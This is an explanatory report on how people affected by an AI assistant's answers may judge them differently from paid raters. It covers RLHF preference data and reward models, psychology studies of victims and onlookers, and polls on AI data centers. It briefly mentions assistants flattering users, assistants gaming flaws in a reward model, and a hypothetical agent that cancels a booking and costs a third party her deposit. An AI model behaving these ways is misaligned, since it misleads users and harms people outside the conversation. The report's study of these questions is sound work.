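# Do people judge AI behavior differently when they are the ones affected?

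## Raters, users and the people an AI's behavior affects

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments. People read a model's answers and record which they think is better, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Many of these raters are paid workers who have no connection to the conversations they read and aren't affected by the answers. People who gain or lose something from an answer may judge it differently.

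Suppose a user and her sister planned their mother's seventieth birthday together, but the sister pulled out a week before and they said harsh things on the phone. That evening, the user asks an assistant what to do. The assistant could give either of two answers. In answer A, it tells her that her anger is justified and drafts a short, cold message for her to send. In answer B, it points out that she hasn't yet heard why her sister pulled out, and suggests calling before sending any message.

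At least three people could judge these answers, and one of them could do so twice. The user is hurt that evening and wants help. A month later, the same user has followed the advice and knows how it went. The sister never saw the conversation, but she receives the cold message or the phone call. A contractor reads the exchange during a shift, picks the better answer and moves on to the next task.

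The user and the sister are both affected persons, because both bear consequences of what the assistant wrote. The sister is also an affected third party, since she bears them without having used the assistant. The contractor is a detached rater: a rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI output becomes data, and this one has nothing riding on the behavior. (The contractor may well have something riding on the job, which is another matter.)

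### Where the judgments come from

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Comparisons are also practical, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The records of which output a person judged better are called preference data.

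Usually, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks a preference on a scale, for instance from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers often then keep only the winner and discard the strength of the preference. A rater with a mild preference would then count the same as one with a strong preference.

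Users supply judgments too. Many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked for a choice. Some companies train on these clicks directly, while others use them only to compare models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that chats may go into training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons or otherwise allows it. In the quarrel, the user can rate the answer that same evening, but the sister has no button to press. The user could in principle return a month later and change her rating, though few people would think to.

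Paid workers still supply a large share of the ratings. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology outlet 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Each contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several generated replies. Contractors are told to look for replies that grasp the user's intent, help accurately and sound suitably warm. Other guidance discourages flattery. They do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests and, in some cases, where the user may live. In some prompts, users ask ChatGPT not to tell anyone what they wrote, which suggests that they did not expect a person to read it.

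A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cited an internal document that put some of these projects at more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, one of the companies that do part of the hiring, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza for The Verge. Longreads notes that Dzieza spoke with dozens of such workers. One of them, identified as Katya, had lost her work in content marketing to automation. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. On her next, she scored strangers' conversations with a chatbot for its tone and how well it followed instructions. Many of the strangers seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their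 English. Katya could judge whether a reply sounded right but could not see whether anyone's English improved.

The people who do this work are often highly educated. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Anthropic uses similar labor. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions workers from data platforms who do "preference selection" and safety evaluation.

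### From choices to a reward model

A pile of choices cannot train an assistant directly in the classic method. It first trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that people are likelier to prefer. The standard way to get from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the exponentiated scores:

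P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the form that most papers use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 for answer A raises its chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88 percent. The formula can also be used to estimate scores from raters' choices. If 100 raters compare the two answers about the sister and 60 choose B, the phone call, the best-fitting scores put B ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

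Training finds such scores by penalizing the reward model more when it gave a rater's choice a lower probability. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. When B's score is 0.41 higher than A's, each rater who chose B adds 0.51 to the total penalty and each rater who chose A adds 0.92. No other gap between the scores gives a smaller total for these 100 people.

Developers rarely buy a hundred judgments of one pair of answers, so the reward model has to generalize. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), shows how. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and in the simplest case the score is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. If raters tend to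 favor answers that suggest hearing the other side, the weights will reflect that, and the model will also favor such answers in quarrels that no rater has read. Liu and colleagues also stress that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 does not mean "good" in any absolute sense.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. The assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity it maximizes is

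average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the assistant in training, and π_ref is a copy from before this stage. KL measures how much the two differ, and τ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the assistant can learn to give odd answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but they still depend on human preference data, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

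In these formulas, the score r depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who made the choice. The typical dataset also leaves that person out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes it as prompts, candidate answers and a label for the winner. The usual analysis assumes one fixed preference behind all the labels and treats disagreement as noise. If a user and a contractor disagree because the answer affects them differently, the reward model cannot represent that difference, and its scores will lean toward the preferences of whoever supplied more of the labels.

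### Where AI judges have replaced people

AI models now do much of the judging instead of people. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first well-documented large-scale use of AI judgments. People wrote a list of principles, and a language model compared pairs of answers using a principle from the list. Training then continued as in ordinary RLHF, with the AI's choices in place of the human raters'.

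A more recent approach gives the AI judge a checklist for each prompt, called a rubric, and uses the resulting score as the training reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, describes this as a way to bring subjective human preferences into training on open-ended tasks. It reports that rubrics often miss criteria or reward the wrong qualities unless refined.

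People still play a part in training AI models, though outsiders can't easily tell how large a part. According to Lambert, AI models now write most of the example answers used in training, but the evidence on preference data is mixed. In academic results, AI labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and how much of each they use is not public. Some automated judgments also depend on human ones. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics for research reports and earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. An AI judge built this way inherits the standpoint of the people who made the comparisons, so if they were all detached raters, the judge is in effect a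 detached rater too.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. That seems fair as a comparison between the two sources. It is less useful for judging bias relative to the people who live with the answers, because contractors rate answers they don't have to live with, and hiring more of them wouldn't change that.

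### The judgment gap

The judgment gap is the difference between affected people's and detached raters' average judgments of the same behavior. With comparisons it is easy to compute:

gap = share of affected people who prefer A − share of detached raters who prefer A

Suppose that, across many quarrels like the one above, 65 percent of users prefer answer A on the evening of the quarrel, compared with 40 percent of detached raters. The gap, users minus raters, is then +25 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and evidence is needed to show how much real users and outsiders differ.

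The comparison needs averages because two contractors often disagree, so one user disagreeing with one contractor proves little. The result also depends on whom a study counts as affected, and affected people on opposite sides of a quarrel need separate averages. If only 15 percent of the sisters prefer answer A, their gap is −25 points, and a study that pooled equal numbers of users and sisters would report a gap of zero even though both groups disagreed sharply with the raters.

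Careless rating can also look like a difference between raters and users. One contractor told Cox about choosing at random without paying attention, or deliberately choosing the worst answer. If a fifth of raters click at random, a true majority of 90 percent appears as 82 percent in the data, and attentive users will seem to differ from raters in general when they differ only from the inattentive ones. Raters who do their best can produce a similar effect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

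The usual quality checks would not reveal a gap between raters' judgments and those of the people an AI's behavior affects. According to Coyne, designers compare raters' labels with their own or measure how well the raters agree with one another. Detached raters could pass both checks perfectly and still disagree with every user and everyone else affected.

### Four differences between an onlooker and an affected person

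When a person goes from watching a situation to being in it, several things usually change together. The four judges of the quarrel differ in all of these ways.

| Judge | Stake | Information | Experience | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user that evening | Her relationship with her sister | Years of history, from her own side | This family, from the inside | Before the consequences |
| The user a month later | The relationship as it now stands | The history, and how her sister reacted | This family, from the inside | After |
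| The sister | The same relationship, from the other end | Her own reasons for pulling out | This family, from the inside | After |
| The paid rater | None | The text, perhaps a summary of earlier chats | Whatever the rater's own life has supplied | Before, with no later news |

A person's stake is what they stand to gain or lose from the behavior they are judging. It can make them more careful, because mistakes will hurt them, but it can also make them partial, because they want to be in the right. Developers already worry about partiality. Lambert lists as an open question whether people who write prompts should also rate the answers, since they may reward sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with or flatter them.

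People can have different information even when none of them has anything to gain. The user knows that her sister has cancelled twice before, and the sister knows that she was in hospital that week. A contractor knows neither fact and has to guess at the user's purpose, which is why the OpenAI project requires a written summary of that purpose before any rating begins. Giving the contractor the whole history might close part of the gap, even though the contractor would be as detached as before.

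Lived experience, including membership in a group, is harder to convey to a rater who lacks it. A rater who was once estranged from a brother has no stake in this quarrel and no special knowledge of it, but may notice that the cold message is the kind people find hard to take back. Similarly, a member of an ethnic or religious group can recognize an insult to the group that an outsider misses, even when it is aimed at a stranger.

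A user's judgment of the same advice can change over time. If she asks an AI for advice about a quarrel, she judges that evening how the advice reads and how it makes her feel, and a month later she can judge what it did. By then she knows more and her stake has changed, so even comparing her own two judgments doesn't isolate the effect of time.

These distinctions matter because they call for different remedies. If the gap comes from missing information, developers have reason to show raters more of the conversation. If it comes from experience, they need to recruit different raters, and if users' judgments change over time, they need to ask users again later. A difference in stake is harder to address, because more context doesn't give a contractor something to lose, and it is far from obvious that developers should want contractors to judge as if they had something to lose.

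The interpretation of a study of the gap therefore depends on which of the four it varied. An experiment that randomly assigns people to gain or lose from a decision, and tells everyone the same facts, isolates the effect of stake. A study that compares users' ratings of their own conversations with strangers' ratings of the transcripts changes stake, information and often experience at once. If the users rate the assistant higher, it may be because it flattered them, or simply because they knew what they were asking for.

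## How doers, victims and onlookers judge the same act

Psychologists have studied how a person's role affects judgment for more than fifty years, mostly by comparing someone who performs an act with someone who watches it. In 1971, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed the actor-observer hypothesis, which says that people attribute their own acts to the situation and other people's acts to character. In the birthday quarrel, the sister would say she pulled out because she was in hospital, and the user would say her sister is unreliable. Jones and Nisbett argued that this happens mainly because people know more about their own circumstances and history than an observer does, and because they look at the situation while the observer looks at them.

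In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies, Bertram Malle found almost no overall effect supporting the actor-observer hypothesis, which psychologists had long treated as settled. The average difference between actors and observers ranged from −0.016 to 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how the explanations were scored. Even at the top of that range, a randomly chosen actor would lean further in the predicted direction than a randomly chosen observer only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

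The average combines two opposite patterns. People tended to blame the situation for their own acts and character for other people's when something bad had happened, and did the reverse when something good had happened. Malle suggested that this may be self-serving rather than a general difference between acting and watching. The hypothesis also held when people explained hypothetical events, which matters because most experiments on moral judgment use hypothetical events too.

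### Moral dilemmas about "you" and about "John"

Explaining an act is different from judging it, since a person can put an act down to bad luck and still think it wrong. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (Nadelhoffer and Feltz, 2008) tested judgments directly with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander throws a switch, diverting it to a side track where it will kill one. Some undergraduates read that they were the bystander, and others that it was a man called John. Of those who read about themselves, 65 percent judged throwing the switch morally permissible, compared with 90 percent of those who read about John. If the students had wanted to excuse themselves, approval should have been higher among those who read about themselves.

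Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether professional philosophers were immune to this effect, since some philosophers defend the use of moral intuitions as evidence by saying that experts' intuitions are more reliable. They gave the trolley case to 49 philosophers. They also gave philosophers and undergraduates a case made famous by Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the others if a visitor shoots one of them.

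| Question | Who answered | Yes, for "you" | Yes, for another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the bystander throw the switch? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| May the bystander throw the switch? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| Must the visitor shoot one villager? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Must the visitor shoot one villager? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |

The philosophers showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction. Tobia and colleagues argue that both groups are making a mistake, because hardly anyone would defend a moral theory that permits one person to do something but forbids it to everyone else in the same position. They accept that "you" and "John" might signal a relevant difference, such as in the motives a philosopher expects of each, but say that someone would have to show this.

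The samples were small. Only 40 undergraduates judged the villagers case, and the percentages work out to 4 of 21 answering yes for "you" and 10 of 19 for the other person. With one more yes in the first group, the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. Later work has not settled the question. *When the killing has been done* (Behnke, Strobel and Armbruster, 2020) cites some studies that found different answers in the first and third person and others that found no difference.

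Some evidence also suggests that people judge themselves more leniently than others. In *Neural correlates of moral judgments in first- and third-person perspectives* (Avram, Hennig-Fast and colleagues, 2014), 16 people marked short moral statements as right or wrong. One statement was that the participant was cruel for having aggressive thoughts toward their child, and its counterpart was the same but about "a person". Participants marked 19 percent of the statements about themselves as right, compared with 51 percent of those about others. The difference is large, but there were only eight statements of each kind, and the significance test appears to treat every answer as independent even though each participant gave many.

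### Harming someone by accident

Readers of a trolley case only imagine acting, but Hirschfeld-Kroen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *When my wrongs are worse than yours*, made people believe that they had really hurt someone. The idea again came from Williams, who described a lorry driver running over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel differently about it than any spectator would, even one beside him in the cab.

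Participants lay in a brain scanner and played a card game with two other people, who were secretly working for the researchers. On each turn, either the participant or one of the others picked a card, and the third player then heard either nothing or an unpleasant burst of noise. The wincing face on the screen was a recording. The participants thought they were learning which cards led to noise, but the order was random, so nobody meant any harm or could have avoided it.

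After each turn, participants rated how wrong the choice had been, from 1 to 4. The 19 people in the analysis rated their own harmful choices slightly more wrong on average (3.03) than the other player's (2.85). After the game, they rated responsibility on a seven-point scale, and the gap was larger, with 5.26 for themselves and 4.16 for the other player. When no noise followed, they rated both players' choices about equally. The scanner study gave weak evidence that the difference appeared only after harm (p = 0.09), but the same researchers found the same pattern more clearly in a preregistered online study with written scenarios.

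When participants had caused the noise themselves, brain scans showed more activity in regions that respond to one's own discomfort. Regions involved in thinking about intentions were less active, but this didn't seem to explain the harsher ratings. Perhaps people who cause an accident judge it more harshly because they pay more attention to the person they hurt.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that people excuse their own bad acts. But Malle's studies measured how people explained why something happened, while this one measured how wrong they thought it was and who they held responsible. These judgments can differ, as when a driver blames the rain for a crash but still feels terrible about it.

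### Victims and perpetrators tell different stories

In all of these experiments, someone other than the participant gets hurt. People affected by an AI's behavior are often the ones who get hurt, so research on victims is more relevant to this report's question.

In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) asked people for two true stories, one about a time someone had angered them and one about a time they had angered someone else. As perpetrators, people usually described their act as making sense and the incident as over. As victims, they tended to describe the act as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and the harm and resentment as continuing. Because the same people told both kinds of story, the difference can't come from perpetrators and victims being different sorts of people.

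The stories also suggest how the two sides come to disagree about an argument. The victim silently puts up with several provocations, then responds to all of them at once. The perpetrator notices only the last one and thinks the victim is overreacting. In the birthday quarrel, the user may be angry about three cancellations while her sister is defending one.

People choose which stories to tell, however, and may pick milder incidents when they were in the wrong. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same story and asking them to identify with either the victim or the perpetrator before retelling it. Both groups shaded the story in their character's favor, so identifying with one side was enough to bias the retelling even when people had nothing to gain. Victims also probably don't just remember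 more than perpetrators. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being hurt and hurting others*, asked 112 children and teenagers for one story about being hurt and one about hurting someone else, and found the two kinds equally long and detailed.

### How much victims and onlookers pay to punish

It is hard to measure from people's stories how strongly they object to an incident. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) measured this by letting people spend money to punish others. In their version of the dictator game, one player got 100 points and decided how many to give to a recipient who had none. Each recipient then got 50 points, which they could spend on punishment, and every point spent took three from the person punished.

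In one condition, recipients could punish the dictator who had decided their own share, while in the other they could punish only a dictator from another group, whose decision had not affected them. Both kinds of punisher had just been subject to someone else's decision and knew the rules and amounts equally well, so the main difference was whether the act they were judging had affected their own share.

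Victims punished dictators about twice as heavily as third parties did. For every 10 points by which a gift fell short of an equal split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and third parties spent 2.1. A dictator who kept an extra 10 points therefore lost about 13.6 points to a victim but only 6.2 to a third party, so keeping them was profitable only when the punisher was a third party. Carpenter and Matthews report in *Norm Enforcement* that they also found weaker punishment by third parties in an earlier experiment. They add that using one third party per group may understate the effect of third parties, since several could together make unfairness unprofitable.

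Fehr and Fischbacher also ran a game in which two players each chose between keeping 10 points and passing them to the other, who would receive triple. Among players who had passed on their own points, 69 percent punished a partner who had kept theirs. Almost as many, 68 percent, punished a stranger who had done the same to another cooperative player. But victims spent an average of 9.21 points and third parties 3.65. Victims and onlookers agreed about whether to punish and disagreed about how much. (In the dictator game they disagreed about both, as fewer third parties punished at all.)

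Preference data that record only which answer won each comparison would miss a difference like that. If affected people and contractors all rejected a harmful answer, the judgment gap would be zero, even if the affected people would pay two and a half times as much as the contractors to prevent it.

It is less clear whether the extra punishment reflects moral judgment. Fehr and Fischbacher argue that a victim may simply want to hit back, so punishment by third parties is better evidence of what people think is right. This favors using detached raters, but onlookers might underestimate the harm. That objection is weak for this game, where everyone knew exactly how many points the victim had lost, but stronger for a family quarrel, where an outsider can only guess how much a cold message hurt.

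A dislike of inequality could also explain much of the gap. Each extra point a dictator keeps is one the recipient loses, so the difference between them grows by two, while the difference between the dictator and an uninvolved player grows by only one. People who dislike earning less than others would then punish more as victims, even if their view of fairness never changed. On this account, third parties who had received a generous gift should have punished another group's dictator less, because they had less reason for envy, but the size of their gift made no significant difference to how much they punished.

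### What victims blame people for

Besides blaming more, victims may blame on different grounds. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) gave 592 people online two stories, one of them about a woman who sprays insecticide near her neighbor's home. Versions of the story differed in whether she believed the neighbor was home and whether the neighbor was unharmed or badly poisoned. Half the participants said how much the woman should be blamed, and the other half said whether they would blame her if they were the neighbor.

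Participants also rated how intentional the act was and how bad the outcome was, and the researchers estimated how strongly each rating predicted blame. For onlookers, intention had a weight of 0.62 and outcome 0.35. For people imagining themselves as the victim, outcome had the larger weight, at 0.52 compared with 0.40 for intention.

Some of this difference may come from how the questions were worded. "Should she be blamed?" is about what she deserves, while "would you blame her?" is about how the participant would react, and people can expect to be angry at someone who doesn't deserve it. Participants also only imagined being the victims. Still, the paper's other experiments help show when a gap is likely. Praise for helpful acts depended more on outcome than on intention from both viewpoints, with no significant difference between them. Onlookers gave less weight to intention when the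 harm was life-threatening than when it was mild, which brought their judgments closer to the victims'.

Contractors rarely learn how things turned out, so they can judge only whether an answer sounds careful and well meant, which is closer to judging intention. Asking them to imagine themselves as the user would not tell them the outcome, which victims seem to weigh most.

### Who acts and who suffers

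The classic actor-observer studies vary who performs an act. When an AI writes an answer, neither the user nor the contractor has performed the act. A difference in how people judge "you" and "John" at the trolley switch is therefore very weak evidence of how the user and the contractor will differ in judging the answer. The difference between them is usually that only the user is affected by it.

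People can judge an act differently depending on who it harms, even when the doer stays the same. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015), 122 students imagined taking an action that would kill either themselves or someone else. They approved about equally of both in cases like the trolley switch, but in cases where they had to jump in front of the trolley or push someone, they approved more of jumping (3.78 versus 3.31 on a six-point scale). In a second study, 422 participants approved even less of sacrificing a close relative than a stranger, so a personal loss to the doer didn't by itself raise approval.

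But people who sacrifice themselves choose to suffer, unlike most people harmed by an AI. Dilemmas about self-driving cars also put participants in hypothetical danger, but there participants judge which rule the cars should follow. The experiments most similar to judging an AI's behavior are those in which someone else acts and the participant may or may not be the person harmed.

| Study | Who acts | Who is harmed |
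|---|---|---|
| *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* | Participant or John | Others |
| Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues | Participant or another player | A third player |
| Sachdeva and colleagues, first study | Participant | Participant or someone else |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, comparison of punishers | Another player | Participant or someone else |
| Li and colleagues, experiments on viewpoint and blame | Someone else | Participant, in imagination, or someone else |

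In one of these experiments, a computer program chose the card on some turns of the card game, and the noise went either to the participant or to the other player. Participants rated how wrong the program's action was each time. This is very nearly the right comparison for this report's question, because the doer is a machine and only the victim changes. However, Hirschfeld-Kroen and colleagues used these turns to find the brain regions that respond to discomfort and left the ratings out of their analysis. Participants also knew that the program chose at random, so they had little to judge beyond the outcome.

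### When the user is partly the doer

Users sometimes take part in what an AI does. In the birthday quarrel, the assistant drafts the cold message but the user sends it, and her sister sees the user as the one who did it. When the user rates that advice a month later, she is partly rating her own behavior. If she resembles the people in Baumeister's study, she will remember the message as understandable and the matter as closed, while her sister still feels hurt. She might then rate the assistant well partly to defend herself.

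Delegation makes the user's part less clear. Suppose a user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to "sort out the restaurant". The agent cancels the booking, and the user's sister loses the deposit she paid. The user now has two things to judge, her instruction and the agent's decision to cancel.

The research on doers supports two opposite predictions about how she would judge the agent. The card game suggests that she would feel more responsible than an onlooker would think she was, and if she takes more of the blame herself, she may blame the agent less. Malle's pattern for bad events suggests that she would look for a cause outside herself, and the agent is an obvious one. She would then judge it more harshly than a contractor reading the same record would.

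If she had paid the deposit herself, she would also be a victim. The insecticide study suggests that she would then care more about the lost money and less about whether the agent had interpreted her instruction reasonably. A contractor might conclude that the agent did what it was told.

A user's part in the act also depends on how much her request leaves to the agent. "Cancel the table" leaves it almost nothing to decide, while "sort out the restaurant" leaves it nearly everything. None of the experiments described here let participants delegate a task, so they can't show how much discretion an agent needs before its user starts to judge it like an onlooker. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign who writes the instruction and who loses the money, then ask participants about the instruction and the agent's conduct separately. If they only compared users with contractors,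 a user's leniency toward an act she ordered could cancel out her anger about losing money.

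## Supporting a rule for everyone but not for oneself

The user in the birthday quarrel might agree that AI assistants should encourage people to hear the other side before sending an angry message, but still want the cold message herself that evening. She and the contractor would then agree about how assistants should behave but choose different answers, because the contractor is judging for users in general and she for herself.

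Researchers have mostly studied this combination of attitudes in disputes over where to build wind farms, waste plants and other unwelcome facilities. It is usually called NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard". Strictly, the term applies only to people who approve of something in general but oppose it where it would affect them.

### What counts as NIMBY

Low local support for a wind farm doesn't show on its own that neighbors favor wind power elsewhere, because some would oppose a wind farm anywhere. The researcher Maarten Wolsink studied opposition before and after three large wind farms were built in the Netherlands and identified four kinds of resistance. According to MaREI's *Public Response to RE Developments* (2018), a working document from an Irish energy research center, Wolsink counted only one as true NIMBYism, which is liking wind power in general but opposing a wind farm in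 one's own neighborhood. Some other residents rejected wind power everywhere, usually because of its effect on the landscape.

In the early 2000s, about 80 percent of people in Britain supported wind energy, but only a quarter of the contracted wind power was in operation. *Re-visiting the ‘Social Gap’* discusses three explanations for this mismatch, one of which is NIMBYism. Another is a democratic deficit, in which most people favor a wind farm but a determined minority wins the planning decision. The third is qualified support, in which people favor wind power under certain conditions, such as sparing valued landscapes, and oppose a particular project because it doesn't meet them. People who would object to the same project in any other town aren't asking for special treatment.

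### Why people object to a project nearby

Someone who supports a rule for everyone but not for themselves may have any of several reasons. Most people assume the reason is free-riding. For example, a town gets electricity from wind turbines wherever they stand but hears them only if they are nearby, so each town does best when another town hosts them.

Residents may also know things that distant supporters don't, such as how sound carries in their valley. Aitken (2010) criticizes wind power researchers for assuming that opponents are ignorant, and points out that objectors are often very knowledgeable. Jones and Eiser (2009) compared people living near four planned wind power sites with people the plans would not affect, and found little evidence of NIMBYism among the neighbors. When neighbors' views of the local plans differed from their views of wind power in general, the reason seemed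 to be that they were unsure what the plans involved.

Other residents think the plan is unfair. *Wind power implementation* (Wolsink, 2007) argues that attitudes to wind power are fundamentally different from attitudes to wind farms, and that fairness explains resistance better than "backyard motives" do. Wolsink and Devilee reached a similar conclusion from a large survey about six decisions on waste facilities. Residents' views of the risks depended on whether they saw an environmental injustice, whether the process seemed fair and how committed they felt to other people, but not on how selfish they were. Residents may also distrust the developer. *Public acceptance of wind energy* (Ruddat, 2022) lists both fairness and trust in the people responsible as influences on acceptance.

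Researchers could separate some of these motives by asking residents about an identical project in another town. A free-rider would accept it there. Someone who thinks it wrong for one town to bear the noise of supplying a whole country's electricity should object there too, and someone who distrusts the company would object wherever that company was building.

In *Invalid theory impedes our understanding* (2006), Wolsink calls NIMBY an invalid concept. That seems too strong, since some people may well fit the strict definition. Surveys are also a weak way to rule out selfishness, because a resident who mainly worries about the view from her home may prefer to say, and even believe, that the plan is unfair. But the critics are right that people often use the label without checking an opponent's general attitude or motive.

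### Votes and polls on AI data centers

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of the 41 results went against data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposed review requirement for certain developments. Elsewhere, voters approved five full bans and twelve partial ones.

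These votes can't show NIMBYism, because the ballots asked people only about their own communities. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll from the month before in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Many who voted against a local data center may also have wanted to stop data centers elsewhere. The same problem affects Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), which attributes a "not in my backyard" attitude to most Americans. Seven in ten opposed a data center in their area, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of them would welcome one elsewhere.

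Several pollsters have asked about both. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers a series of surveys of registered voters. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) is a memo for Climate Power, a clean energy campaign group. Two more polls date from August 2026: ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, and YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

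| Poll | Date | In general: support / oppose | In own community: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | 65% / 14% | 51% / 26% |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 45% / 42% | 36% / 52% |
| Change Research | April 2026 | 36% / 53% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Global Strategy Group | April 2026 | 43% / 34% | 35% / 44% |
| ITIF | August 2026 | 31% / 33% (for training AI) | 26% / 46% (any new data center) |
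| YouGov | August 2026 | 20% good / 51% bad for the country | nearly two-thirds oppose |

In every poll that measured both, support was lower for local data centers than for data centers nationally, but we can learn little about individuals from these totals. In the Global Strategy Group poll, 43 percent supported data centers nationally and 44 percent opposed one locally. These two groups could overlap completely or not at all, so the share of strict NIMBYs, who support data centers nationally but oppose one locally, could be anywhere from zero to 43 percent.

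When the two percentages add up to more than 100, however, some people must have given both answers:

smallest possible share of NIMBYs = general support + local opposition − 100%

In April 2026, Change Research also asked voters about data centers near their own homes, and at least 73 percent were opposed. Since 36 percent supported data centers nationally, at least 9 percent must have supported them nationally but opposed them locally, assuming everyone answered both questions. The YouGov poll suggests that fewer than a third of local opponents can be NIMBYs in this strict sense, since only 20 percent of Americans think new data centers are good for the country. General approval has fallen too far for NIMBYism to explain most of the local opposition.

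Even that 9 percent may include people who want no exemption for themselves, since someone could support data centers in remote places but oppose them near anyone's home. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), another poll for Climate Power, 52 percent opposed building any data centers in areas where people live, while 16 percent supported building them near communities, including their own.

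*Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) compares individual people's answers and reports the reverse of NIMBYism. About 10 percent of the 2,187 respondents supported a national, state or county ban on data centers but also supported a proposed data center in their own county. The researchers attribute this to confusion, since a ban would stop the local project. But some respondents may have wanted a ban that exempted their local project. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium and said she would have signed it with an exemption for a data center that the town of Jay had already approved on the site of a closed mill. People in a town like Jay could support a ban elsewhere and still want the jobs from a local data center.

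Evidence on whether people who live near data centers view them differently is mixed. Global Strategy Group found that voters in counties with existing data centers held much the same views as voters overall. Rural voters in counties with disputed projects were more hostile, with 34 percent favorable and 46 percent unfavorable, compared with 39 and 35 percent nationally. The disputes may have made residents hostile, or residents who were already hostile may have started them. In another poll, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Most opponents therefore aren't reacting to one nearby, but without the same figure for supporters, we can't tell whether neighbors are more opposed than other people.

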